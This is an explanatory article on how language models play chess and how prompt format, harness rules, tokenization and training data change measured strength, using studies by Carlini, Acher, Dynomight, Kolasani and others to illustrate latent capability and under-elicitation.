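# What language models playing chess reveal about latent capabilities and elicitation

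## Chess notation, ratings and how a language model plays

A large language model is a program trained to continue text by predicting what comes next in an enormous body of writing. That writing includes many records of chess games, so some models can play chess even though nobody built them for it. How well they play depends surprisingly heavily on how the game appears in the prompt, the text that the user supplies. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a set of chess puzzles, each with the moves of the game it came from. He then replaced the real games with absurd but legal ones that ended in the same positions. The model solved about half as many puzzles, though the model itself had not changed. It isn't obvious which score, if either, measures its strength at chess.

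### Writing a game down

Each square on a chessboard is named by a letter for its column (a to h, from White's left) and a digit for its row (1 to 8, from White's side). In Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN), a move is written as a capital letter for the piece followed by the square it goes to, so Nf3 moves a knight to f3. Pawns get no letter, so e4 moves a pawn to e4. An x marks a capture, a plus sign marks a check, and O-O means castling on the king's side.

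Portable Game Notation (PGN) is the usual text format for whole games. Readers of the newsgroup rec.games.chess wrote the standard, the *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994). A PGN record starts with headers in square brackets and continues with the moves in SAN. Here is a game in which both sides have pushed the king's pawn and White has brought out a knight:

```
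[White "Player A"]
[Black "Player B"]
[Result "*"]

1. e4 e5 2. Nf3
```

The asterisk marks an unfinished game. Optional headers give the players' ratings, so a prompt writer can present the game as one between grandmasters.

A chat service splits the same opening into separate messages. The user sends e4, the assistant answers e5, and the user sends Nf3. The service adds markers showing who wrote each message, so the moves no longer form the continuous line found in game archives.

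Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN) drops the moves and describes the position they lead to:

```
rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2
```

The long first field describes the board row by row, starting from Black's side. Lower-case letters are black pieces, capitals are white pieces, and digits count empty squares, so "pppp1ppp" is four black pawns, an empty square, and three more black pawns. The next three fields give the side to move (b for Black), the castling still possible, and the square for en passant, a special pawn capture (a dash here because there is none). The last two fields give the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move and the number of the current move.

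A move list does not show the board, so the reader has to replay the game to work out the position. Even a single move can be incomplete, since "Nf3" does not include the square the knight came from. FEN records the position directly but leaves out the moves that led to it, and many different games can end in the same position. FEN also takes some decoding. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) found that models scored markedly better on *ChessQA*, a benchmark of 3,500 chess questions, when the prompt also listed where each piece stood, although the FEN already contained that information.

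Even writing a single SAN move can require knowledge of the position. If White has knights on c3 and g1 that can both go to e2, the player must write Nge2 to show that the g1 knight moved. But if a black bishop on b4 pins the c3 knight, so that moving it would expose the white king to capture, only the g1 knight can go to e2 and the correct text is Ne2. For this reason Wen and colleagues ask for moves in the format of the Universal Chess Interface (UCI), a protocol for connecting chess engines (programs that play chess, such as Stockfish) to other software. *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, by Meyer-Kahlen, one of the format's two designers, describes a move as the starting square followed by the destination, such as e2e4, or e7e8q for a pawn that becomes a queen. The opening above is e2e4 e7e5 g1f3. Each move has one spelling, so a grading program can compare strings.

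### From predicting text to playing

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, short chunks that may be a word, part of a word, or a character or two of a chess move. Each run of the network over the text so far, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Carlini wrote a small program that uses a language model to play chess. It sends the model the game's PGN up to the current move, with a header naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, and takes the next move from the text the model generates. After 1. e4, for example, the model generated e5. The program checks that the move is legal, adds the opponent's reply and sends the longer record back. The model receives only this text and has no separate board to consult.

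The model produces a likely move, which is usually also a good one because most games that people post online are decent. An exception is the "Bongcloud", a joke opening in which White moves the king forward on move two. The model copied it with Black, which is one of the worst replies available. Carlini guesses that opponents tend to answer the joke by copying it. In another game, his colleague castled kingside, written O-O, and the model continued with "-O", which is reasonable as text but changed the opponent's move to O-O-O, castling queenside.

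The program around the model is called the harness, and its rules affect the score. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) lets a model request the board or a list of legal moves before it chooses. The model gets three attempts at each step and ten steps per move, and forfeits the game if it runs out. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) supplies the legal moves in the prompt but stops play at the first illegal or unreadable answer. A model that often garbles its first attempt would therefore last longer under the *LLM CHESS* rules.

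Models also differ in their training and in how users reach them:

- A base model has only learned to continue text. Given half a game in PGN, it writes more of the game.
- A chat model has had further training to answer in a dialogue of user and assistant turns.
- A completion model continues the user's text directly. The term describes how the developer serves the model, whatever its training.
- A reasoning model has had training to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are examples.

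The categories overlap. OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to follow instructions but served it as a completion model. It could beat Carlini, a casual player, whereas the chat model GPT-4 at the time could not play a full game against him without making illegal moves. Reasoning models are hard to define from outside because developers publish little about how they make them. Kolasani and colleagues counted a model as a reasoning model if its developer advertised it as "reasoning" or "thinking".

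### Ratings

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength that has meaning only in comparison with other ratings. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. For an expected score of 75%, E is 0.75, so 10^((Rb − Ra)/400) must equal 1/3, and the lead Ra − Rb is 400 × log10(3), or about 191 points. The table in the international chess federation's rating regulations (FIDE, 2023) lists 193 points for the same score. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91%.

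The formula can also be used in reverse to rate a model without entering it in tournaments. Kolasani and colleagues played models against an engine called Dragon 1 at several settings, each with a known approximate rating, and found the rating at which a model's expected total score equals its actual one. They added 35 points because the models always played Black, which is at a slight disadvantage. The same method gives a player that picks legal moves at random a rating of about −122.

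That figure is on the chess.com scale, where the average user has a rating of about 611. Lichess, another large playing site, starts everyone at 1500 and has a median close to that. FIDE publishes no rating below 1400. Each has its own pool of players and its own rating system (Lichess uses Glicko-2, a relative of Elo), and Lichess' *FAQ* warns against comparing numbers between them. A model rated 1500 might be a middling player or a fairly strong one, depending on the site. Lichess also rates its puzzles, treating each as an opponent that wins whenever a user fails to solve it. A puzzle's rating estimates how difficult it is for people, so solving half the puzzles rated 1900 does not show that a model has a playing rating of 1900.

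### Grading single moves

Learning about a player from game results is slow, so researchers also grade individual moves. The most detailed measure is regret, which is the engine's evaluation of its own best move minus its evaluation of the model's move, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). If the best move leaves White half a pawn ahead (+50) and the move White plays leaves White 30 centipawns behind (−30), the regret is 80 centipawns.

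Average regret can be misleading because a few missed checkmates can dominate it. A forced checkmate has no natural value in pawns, so each research group picks a number. Kolasani and colleagues use 1,000 centipawns, while in the puzzle tests of Lesort and colleagues a missed mate can count as 200,000. In the latter group's games, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro had a mean regret of 4,608 centipawns, about five queens per move, but a median of 47. Regret also doesn't reflect how much a mistake changes the chance of winning. By a Lichess formula that converts centipawns into winning chances, going from an equal position to a pawn down lowers them by about 9 percentage points, while going from nine pawns up to eight lowers them by about 1.5, though both count as a regret of 100. An illegal move produces no position to evaluate, so in games regret covers only legal moves.

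The illegal-move rate is the share of a model's attempted moves that the rules forbid. It doesn't measure how good the legal moves are. Lesort and colleagues had Qwen3.8 27B play 30 short games against Stockfish from the starting position and common openings, with at most ten moves per game for the model. None of its 275 attempted moves was illegal, but it was checkmated in 14 of the games. The rate also depends heavily on the harness. The models in this study were shown the legal moves, and the researchers counted unreadable answers as illegal, so the rate partly measured formatting.

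Puzzle accuracy is the share of puzzles solved. A puzzle is a position, usually from a real game, with one clearly best continuation. Lesort and colleagues require every move of the solution, whereas Wen and colleagues check only the first. The difference is large for long puzzles, since a model that finds each move 80% of the time, independently, completes a five-move solution only about a third of the time. A decent second-best move scores zero under either rule. Puzzles also exclude the ordinary positions that make up most of chess, where no continuation is clearly best. Lesort and colleagues found prompts that raised puzzle accuracy, but mean regret in games did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

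### Latent capability and elicitation

Each of these measures records what a model did under one prompt and one harness. A latent capability is something a model can do with its existing weights (the numbers set by training) but does not show under the usual prompt. Carlini encountered one when he set up Lichess puzzles for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Lichess distributes the puzzles as FEN, but the model played well only from the full text of a game, so he had to trace each puzzle back to its source game and recover the moves. Giving the model only the FEN would have hidden most of its skill.

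Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show an ability. Methods include changing the prompt, giving worked examples, sampling several answers, fine-tuning (a further round of training), and changing the network's activations, the internal values it computes as it runs. Fine-tuning alters the weights, so it may teach the model something new. Prompting avoids this problem because it leaves the weights unchanged. Lesort and colleagues used software to search for better prompts, and raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite on chess puzzles from 26.3% to 33.9% by adding some solved examples and a little chess advice to a one-sentence instruction.

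Under-elicitation happens when a test fails to draw out an ability the model has, so the model scores below what it could. Kolasani and colleagues report a clear case. OpenAI's o4-mini, set to low reasoning effort, scored 22 points in 30 games against a random mover when the harness showed it the board as a diagram of chess symbols, and 28.5 when the harness used FEN instead. Thirty games is a small sample, but the gap is more than twice its standard error even on pessimistic assumptions. FEN includes castling rights, which the diagram lacks, though the model could ask for the legal moves in both versions. The same change made almost no difference for xAI's Grok 3 Mini, which went from 61.7% to 63.3%. A prompt that under-elicits one model can be adequate for another, so a benchmark that uses a single format for all models will rank some of them wrongly.

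Chess makes it easier than in many fields to tell an ability that a test missed from one that was never there. An engine can grade any move in any position on the same scale, while many other fields need experts or another language model to judge answers. Researchers can therefore try one model under dozens of prompts. The whole study by Lesort and colleagues, with eight models and 141 runs of prompt search, cost about $800. New test positions are also easy to produce. Carlini's games reached positions that had never appeared online, and the model kept playing well, so it could not have been reciting. Lesort and colleagues took their puzzles from a public database and cannot rule out that the models saw some of them in training, so they released scripts that build a new set from more recent games.

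## How the wording and format of the prompt change playing strength

In 2023, people posted videos of ChatGPT making illegal chess moves. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a post from that year, showed that the chatbot could play legally for 20 to 30 moves if the user sent it all the moves so far on each turn. The opening message told the model to play Black as a grandmaster, win as quickly as possible, and reply with only its next move in algebraic notation. After White's third move, for example, the user sent "1. e4 f5 2. Nh3 fxe4 3. Nf4" rather than just "Nf4".

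With this prompt, ChatGPT-3.5 checkmated the writer on move 19, after a deliberately bizarre opening, and checkmated the weakest Stockfish setting on Lichess on move 22. Against the next setting, it was two queens and a rook ahead on move 33 when it tried to capture its own queen. Against the third, material was even until it tried to move a rook through its own pawn on move 20. In ordinary conversation, the model could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 against the writer and by move 14 against the weakest Stockfish. The estimate of about 1000 Elo for the prompted model is rough because the writer had played no other games with ChatGPT-3.5. The effect was smaller for GPT-4, which checkmated the writer in 24 moves while chatting, without the prompt.

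The model could see every move in both formats, since the ordinary conversation included them one message at a time. The writer guesses that a complete score (the record of a game) looks more like the games in the training text, few of which alternate between two speakers. But the prompt also gave the model a different role and an instruction not to comment, and six games don't show which change made the difference.

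A model can play badly in one format and well in another for at least three reasons. The format may be rare in its training text, so it predicts moves poorly there. The format may also make the position too hard for the model to reconstruct reliably. Finally, the model may find a decent move but forfeit because its reply breaks the test harness's rules, for example by surrounding the move with conversational text.

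### Staying close to a list of moves

Slatton (2023) tried to build a chess bot on GPT-4, hoping for about 1000 Elo. He gave the model long instructions and descriptions of the board, and had it reason in writing, but it lost badly to an engine searching to a depth of one. He then gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a PGN-style prompt that imitated a grandmaster game. This model beat level 4 of Stockfish on Lichess, lost respectably to level 5, and never attempted an illegal move. Someone replying in the same thread advised against verbose prompts, board descriptions and written reasoning, and recommended staying "close to a pure list of moves".

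Slatton changed the model and the prompt together, so his results don't isolate the effect of the prompt. He attributed most of the difference to how chat models are trained. But long prompts also failed for Saplin, who runs the leaderboard behind *LLM CHESS*. A simple prompt never got a model to the end of a game, and extending it didn't help. Extra instructions don't give a model the ability to track a board, and for a completion model they also make the text less like anything in a game archive.

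The headers at the top of a PGN record are also extra text, but they belong in game archives. Carlini's headers gave the two players ratings of 2900 and 2800. He says this matters little, but he did not test it. The ratings could plausibly matter, because a model trained to predict moves should predict worse ones when the prompt implies weak players.

### A stray space and an unfinished castling move

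A single space at the end of a prompt can weaken play. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger who tested a range of language models at chess in November 2024, tried prompts such as "1. e4 e5 2." with and without a space at the end. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, played far worse with the space. Cook (2025) explains the probable cause in *Practical consequences of tokenization details*.

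The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually attaches a space to the word after it. For ChatGPT, "hello" at the start of a text is token 15339, while "hello" after a space is token 24748, a different symbol to the network. In a game record, the space before a move is therefore part of the move's first token. If the prompt stops at "2.", the next token should start with a space, as it does in practically every game in the training text. If the prompt already ends in a space, that space is a separate token, and the model has to continue with a token that doesn't start with one. Game records almost never contain that sequence, although the two prompts look the same to a person.

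The castling error Carlini found, in which the model turned "O-O" into "O-O-O", also happens at a token boundary. If White has just castled, the prompt ends at "O-O", and either "-O" or Black's reply is a valid continuation. This ambiguity doesn't arise when Black castles, because the number of White's next move follows and shows that the move is complete. Adding a space after White's move would also show this, but it would cause the trailing-space problem. A safer harness omits the space and rejects any continuation that does not start with one.

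These faults are easy to fix once noticed. A tester who hasn't noticed them would see a model that plays weakly or occasionally changes its opponent's move, and could reasonably conclude that the model is bad at chess.

### Examples and repetition in a chat

Chat models need more help, because the service puts its own markers between the game and the reply. Dynomight found in a first post that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was far ahead of almost every other model, and tried to explain why in a second post a week later. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarises the result of the second post, which was that the chat model GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct after a good deal of prompt engineering. The two changes that helped most were including three examples of a list of moves with the expected answer, and having the model repeat all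 the moves of the game before adding its own, which Dynomight called regurgitation.

Three examples are far too few to teach a model chess, so they presumably helped by showing it what kind of text should come next. Since only the prompt had changed, the ability to play better was already latent in the model.

Repetition is harder to explain because it adds no information. It may restore the familiar format of a game record, which the chat markers interrupt. Once the model has copied "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3." into its own turn, the next move continues an unbroken record, much as it would for a completion model.

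The other possibility is that the model uses the extra text to work out the position. Each forward pass has a fixed amount of computation, but later passes can draw on the results of earlier ones. Copying out a long game gives the network dozens of additional passes before it chooses a move, and it could use them to update an internal record of where the pieces stand. Willison describes the trick as a way to help the model reconstruct the state of the board. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* similarly suggests that when the full score is sent every turn, the network might store a board position at each of the repeated moves, even though the moves themselves are redundant.

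An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by having the model repeat the game in an unusual notation, which would keep the extra passes and the information about the moves but lose the familiar format. If the model still improved as much, the format could not be the main reason. The extra passes and the familiar format may well work together. Format also matters in fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 played much better after fine-tuning on games written as a single block than after fine-tuning on the same moves split between speakers.

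### Giving the position instead of the moves

In *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT-3.5 played worse with FEN strings than with the full record of moves, even though a FEN should save the model the work of replaying the game. The model had trouble keeping the FEN correct from the start, made its first illegal move on move 7, and made many more from about move 13. A board drawn in Unicode chess symbols did not work either. The writer thought the model had seen few FENs in training. If so, the unfamiliar format hurt this model's play more than skipping the replay helped. The test was demanding, however, because the model had to write updated FENs as well as read them.

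Some models soon became much better at reading FEN. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), a benchmark from the search company Kagi, gave each model the same 1,000 puzzles in that format. GPT-4 solved 19.5% of them and gave an illegal move on 18.3%. GPT-4o solved 50.1% and gave an illegal move on 12.7%. Claude 3 Opus solved 7.2%, and nearly half of its answers were illegal.

GPT-4o's result is compatible with the poor play that Dynomight had to repair, though it looks strong by comparison. If a model breaks the rules in 12.7% of positions, independently each time, it has about a 7% chance of playing 20 moves without an illegal one (0.873 to the power of 20). This is only a rough guide, because puzzle positions are sharper than most, but it shows how a modest error rate can ruin whole games when the harness allows no retries. In Adam Karvonen's tests, many of GPT-4's losses to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct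 came from illegal moves, according to *Rauno's Shortform*.

Wen and colleagues measured how much trouble models still had with FEN in 2025 by adding a plain list of where each piece stood to the prompt. The list raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on *ChessQA* from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. In one of the 50 tasks the correct answer is this list, so a model could gain there by copying it. But that task has only 100 of the 3,500 questions and can account for at most 2.9 points, so most of the improvement must have come from questions where the model had to use the list. Replacing the examples of how to format an answer had almost no effect. Claude stayed at 14.5% and Gemini went from 24.1% to 23.4%.

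Stronger models with room to reason in writing have much less difficulty. GPT-5 with its thinking mode on scored 97% on the structural part of *ChessQA*, which covers tasks such as listing legal moves, finding the piece that gives check, and applying up to 15 moves to a FEN and writing out the new one. It used an average of 9,142 tokens per question across the benchmark. Wen and colleagues found cases where it put a knight on the wrong square or invented a piece, and then reasoned from the wrong board. They tried the piece list only on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it's unclear how much GPT-5 would have gained from it. Prompt wording still made a difference to some models in 2026, when Lesort and colleagues' automatic prompt search raised the puzzle score of Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite.

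### Boards, legal moves and tools compared

Kolasani and colleagues made the broadest comparison of formats. They tested two reasoning models, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, both at low reasoning effort, and changed one or two features of their harness at a time. By default, the harness provides the board (a diagram of Unicode symbols) and the legal moves only on request, and it does not show earlier moves. Each score below is a percentage from 30 games against a random mover.

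| Setting | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Both in the prompt, so the model only has to move | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board drawn with ordinary letters | 63.3 | 88.3 |
| Board as FEN | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Board as FEN, no access to legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Default plus earlier moves | 75.0 | 76.7 |
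| Both in the prompt, plus earlier moves | 66.7 | 95.0 |

A score from thirty games is imprecise. If every game ended in a win or a loss, a score of p would have a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/30). For o4-mini's score of 73.3%, the standard error would be 8.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 16 points either way.

The real margin of error is smaller because these models drew many of their games. In a longer run of 74 games, o4-mini had 32 wins, 41 draws and one loss, calculated from the percentages Kolasani and colleagues report. At those rates, the margin on a 30-game score is about 9 points. Grok 3 Mini had 10 wins, 41 draws and one loss in 52 games, which gives a margin of about 8 points, also for a 30-game score. A comparison of two settings combines the errors of both, so a difference has to reach roughly 13 points for o4-mini and 11 for Grok before chance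 becomes an unlikely explanation.

Four differences pass a 95% test even on the pessimistic assumption that no game was drawn. o4-mini gained 21.7 points from FEN, 20.0 from having the legal moves in the prompt, and 23.4 from having both the board and the legal moves there, while Grok fell 26.6 points when it lost access to the legal moves. Allowing for draws adds o4-mini's 15-point gain from a board drawn with letters and Grok's 13.3-point gain from seeing the earlier moves. These two are less secure, since the table allows sixteen such comparisons and about one in twenty would pass by luck. All the other differences could be noise, including Grok's 10-point gain when it only had to move.

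The proper comparison for the row without legal moves is the FEN row, because Kolasani and colleagues ran both settings with FEN boards, as their appendix explains. Without the list of legal moves, o4-mini fell from 95.0 to 86.7, which is within the margin of error, and Grok fell from 63.3 to 36.7. In their main text, they compare the row with the default instead, which makes o4-mini appear to have improved by more than 10 points after losing the list.

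The two models seem to have had different problems. Grok scored about the same with all three kinds of board but did much worse when it had to work out which moves were legal, so reading the board cannot have been its only difficulty. The notation itself seems to have mattered for o4-mini, because the letters and the Unicode symbols show the same position. Chess symbols are presumably rarer than letters in training text, though Kolasani and colleagues did not test whether this explains the difference.

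The paper attributes the gains from putting everything in the prompt to the difficulty of choosing between actions in a dialogue. That may be part of it, but changing only the board format to FEN raised o4-mini's score to 95.0 even though the model still had to choose between actions. A list of legal moves may also help a model that reads the diagram badly. Each UCI move begins with a piece's starting square, so the list shows where every piece that can move is. Forfeits can't explain o4-mini's weaker default score, because it did not forfeit any of the 74 games.

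Including the game's earlier moves in the prompt cut o4-mini's blunders from 11.2% of its moves to 1.6%, and Grok's from 9.1% to 3.5%. A blunder here is a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points, by the Lichess formula. Yet o4-mini's score against an opponent that moves at random rose only from 73.3 to 76.7. One reason may be that a player can fail to win without blundering. For example, a player who is a queen ahead but shuffles pieces until the game reaches the 100-move limit gets only a draw. Of o4-mini's 41 draws in the longer run, 21 came from reaching that limit.

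The harness wrote the history in UCI with commas between the moves, as in "1. e2e3 g8f6, 2. a2a4 e7e5". Game archives don't use this format, so this setting didn't test PGN either and has little bearing on the advice to imitate a game record.

### Losing to the harness

For many other models, forfeits decided the result. Among the 44 models that scored above zero in the main tests by Kolasani and colleagues, failures to follow instructions ended 71.9% of games for the average non-reasoning model and 24.4% for the average reasoning model. Of these failures, 62.1% were replies in which the program could not find a valid action, and 37.9% were illegal moves. Models made some of the illegal moves right after requesting and receiving a list of legal ones, so having the list in the prompt did not guarantee that they would use it.

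Another 35 models scored zero against an opponent that played random moves. They included four versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the same line of chat models as ChatGPT-3.5, and each lost all 30 games by giving too many invalid replies. This harness offered them the current board and every legal move, which is far more help than a bare list of the moves played. ChatGPT-3.5 had beaten the weakest Stockfish when each message included the full record of moves. The comparison is loose, since the versions may differ and the 2023 evidence is only a few games. Even so, the zero scores clearly understate what these models could do.

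Kolasani and colleagues also separated choosing a move from reporting it. DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 32.3% against the random mover and completed only 62.4% of its games. They then had R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini propose answers, while another model from the GPT-4.1 family read the proposals and wrote the reply. This group completed every game and scored 62.9%. With the same arrangement, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 41.9% to 78.9%. The chess strength must have come mainly from the reasoning models, because GPT-4.1 mini won no games when it filled both roles.

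A forfeit counts as zero, so R1 scored 32.3/62.4, or about 52%, in the games it completed. If it would have done equally well in the games it forfeited, forfeits account for about 20 of the 31 points that the group recovered. By the same calculation, Gemini, which completed 73.6% of its games alone, scored about 57% in those games, and forfeits account for 15 of the 37 points recovered. The rest may have come from comparing several proposals before moving, or from forfeits being more common in games that were already difficult.

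## Why some model versions play far better than others

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on 18 September 2023. The same day, Slatton put its strength at about 1800 Elo, after games against Stockfish levels that he rated at 1700 and 2000. Even in the games it lost, the model could predict the move Stockfish would use to punish its mistake. Slatton had previously reported that GPT could not play chess, and he now limited that claim to the chat models. Others soon repeated his result, and *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* added a correction that its estimate of about 1000 Elo was out of date.

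The model was unremarkable apart from its chess. Willison notes that OpenAI described it as having "similar capabilities as GPT-3 era models". GPT-4 was better at most other tasks.

### Acher's 878 games

The early reports were based on few games, with different prompts and opponents. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) ran a more systematic test with a budget of $100. Four OpenAI models played 878 games against either an opponent that moved at random or Stockfish 16, which he weakened to estimated ratings between 1300 and 2000.

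The completion models received a PGN record with headers for a world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi. The chat models tended to answer this prompt with explanations, so Acher told them to play as a grandmaster and then sent each move of the game as a separate message. The game ended if a model's reply was not a legal move. The table leaves out 73 games that began with random moves.

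| Model | Served as | Games against Stockfish | Ended by an illegal reply | Games against a random mover | Ended by an illegal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Completion | 439 | 16% | 61 | 26% |
| text-davinci-003 | Completion | 52 | 98% | 21 | 100% |
| gpt-4 | Chat | 94 | 32% | 85 | 31% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 30 | 93% | 23 | 74% |

With illegal replies counted as losses, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 142 points in its 439 games against Stockfish. Its opponents' ratings averaged about 1830 (calculated from Acher's figures), so this score gives the model a rating of 1696. The rating depended on temperature, which controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. It was 1742 at a temperature of 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, and 1519 at 0.8.

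Acher's final estimate is 1750, plus or minus 50, at a temperature of 0. Chance alone would produce a margin nearly that wide in a few hundred games. The ratings of the weakened Stockfish levels are also estimates, made for a particular version of the engine, so the true uncertainty is larger. GPT-4's rating of 1305 is even less certain, because the model scored only 4.5 points in 94 games and one more win would have raised its rating by nearly 40 points. The gap of about 400 points is still too large to be due to chance.

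In 99 games, Acher replaced the headers with those of an invented tournament in Rennes, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played just as well. But both sets of headers gave the players ratings above 2600, so this does not show how well the model would play if the header named weak players. In the 73 games that began with ten random moves, the model made only two illegal moves, although it can hardly have seen many of those positions before.

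### How often the model broke the rules

Carlini reported that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had played at least a few thousand moves without an invalid one. Acher found that 16% of its games ended in an illegal reply, but this is a rate per game, whereas Carlini counted moves. Acher recorded 70 illegal replies in 23,066 moves, or 0.3% of moves, which adds up to about 15% over a game of about 50 moves, the usual length of his games. Another tester, in the thread under Slatton's post, also found that about 0.3% of the model's moves were illegal, in a sample of 8,000.

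In 53 of the 70 replies, the model wrote "1-0" or "1-", the text that ends a PGN record when White has won. Nearly all of these came when the model was playing Black and losing badly. Acher checked 48 of the positions with Stockfish and found that White had a forced mate in 19 and was more than five pawns ahead in another 25. He notes that one could say the model resigned. Few of the 70 replies were mistakes about how the pieces move.

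His headers may have encouraged this, though he does not discuss it. Both versions gave the result as "1-0", so the model was continuing the record of a game that White had already won. Carlini's headers gave the result as a draw.

Of the other 17 replies, six promoted a pawn without naming the new piece (gxh8= instead of gxh8=Q) and five began a comment of the kind found in annotated games. Only six, or about one in 3,800 moves, were impossible moves, such as moving a pinned piece. At that rate, nearly half of all 3,000-move runs would contain none, so Carlini's experience is unsurprising.

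GPT-4 looks worse when the replies are sorted this way. Nearly all of its 30 illegal replies, out of 4,527 moves, were impossible moves. GPT-4 failed in twice as large a share of games as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but it broke the rules of chess about 25 times as often per move.

### Dynomight's first study

In November 2024, Dynomight extended the comparison to models from other developers, testing thirteen models against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty setting. The prompt told each model to be a chess grandmaster, use standard notation and choose its next move, according to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024). Rauno describes a huge gap between gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and the other models.

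Dynomight ran the open models at a temperature of 0.7, with their weights compressed to lower precision, and the OpenAI models at their default temperature of 1. For the open models, Dynomight's software restricted the output to legal moves. OpenAI's service did not allow this, so its models had up to ten attempts at each move. If none was legal, Dynomight chose a legal move at random.

No model could forfeit a game under these rules, unlike in Acher's test. A commenter on Hackaday thought this made the test an unfair measure of playing strength, because illegal moves are the main weakness of language models at chess. The rules helped models that could not follow the game, which makes their losses more striking. But when a model's preferred move is illegal, the replacement may be little better than random, so a poor result could come from bad judgement about moves or from losing track of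 the board.

The difference in temperature can't explain the ranking. Acher's results suggest that a high temperature lowers gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating by over 200 points, but the model ranked far above the open models despite playing at a higher temperature. The effect of the compression is harder to judge because Dynomight used it for all the open models and none of the others.

### A hidden chess engine

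The way the model plays does not fit the theory that it calls a chess engine. One reader of Dynomight's post was willing to bet that OpenAI had cheated in this way, which would explain why a single model was so much better than related models.

A chess engine doesn't make illegal moves or start writing an annotator's comment mid-game. It also doesn't copy a joke opening, as the model did for Carlini. An engine chooses its move from the current position, so Carlini's absurd game histories should not have halved the model's puzzle score if an engine was choosing the moves. OpenAI could in principle have built a system that imitates all these faults, but a model that continues game records would have them anyway.

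### Chess games in the training data

In December 2023, OpenAI researchers disclosed in an appendix to a paper on training strong models with answers from weaker ones that GPT-4's pretraining data (the text from which it first learned to predict tokens) included chess games in PGN. They had kept only games between players rated 1800 or higher. Willison quotes the disclosure and thinks it explains why no other company's model had shown any talent for chess by November 2024.

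The rating filter shows that OpenAI selected chess games on purpose, since ordinary web text would include games by players of all levels. The filter set a minimum rating of 1800, and many of the players may have been much stronger, so it does not mean that the model should play at 1800.

The disclosure is about GPT-4 and does not mention gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Adam Karvonen guesses from the model's strength that its training data included a similar collection. A commenter under Rauno's post suggests that perhaps 1 to 4% of the documents in OpenAI's training data are chess games, though the share of tokens would be smaller because the games are short. OpenAI has not confirmed either guess.

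People have also looked for signs that OpenAI worked on chess specifically. Someone in Slatton's thread pointed out that a chess test had appeared in OpenAI's public collection of evaluations six months earlier. This shows that somebody was interested in measuring chess ability, but not that OpenAI trained a model on chess games. A commenter under Dynomight's post mentioned an OpenAI employee who had publicly fine-tuned a model on chess games. The linked post dates from January 2024, about four months after the release of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so it is weak evidence about how OpenAI made that model.

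There is better evidence that training data can change playing strength. Karvonen trained small language models on chess games alone and reports that one trained entirely on Stockfish's games played 100 to 200 Elo points better than its counterpart. He warns that the comparison favoured this model because he measured strength in games against Stockfish, and because the training set included some games between Stockfish and an opponent that moved at random, which may have prepared the model for strange positions.

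The puzzle results in *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* also point towards training data as an explanation. All the models were chat models and answered the same prompt, so chat training in general can't explain the differences. GPT-4 solved 19.5% of the puzzles, Claude 3 Sonnet 2.3% and Mistral Large 0.4%. Kagi found these gaps much larger than those on mainstream reasoning benchmarks.

Kagi then tried Connect 4, which has simpler rules than chess but presumably far fewer written records of games. Every model failed, and Kagi concluded that the shortage of records was the reason. That conclusion now looks too strong. After further changes to the prompt, the best model played at the level of "maybe a four year old", so at least some of the failure was due to poor elicitation.

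Training data is a less convincing explanation for the differences among OpenAI's own models. GPT-4 was trained on the selected games but still played much worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in Acher's test.

### Tuning and the chat interface

Acher considers his results the first solid evidence that chat training can harm a model's performance on a clearly defined task, but they are less conclusive than that. GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct may differ in pretraining data and size as well as later training. Their prompts also differed. The completion model received the game as an unbroken record, while GPT-4 received the moves in separate messages, a format that had already made ChatGPT-3.5 play worse in other tests.

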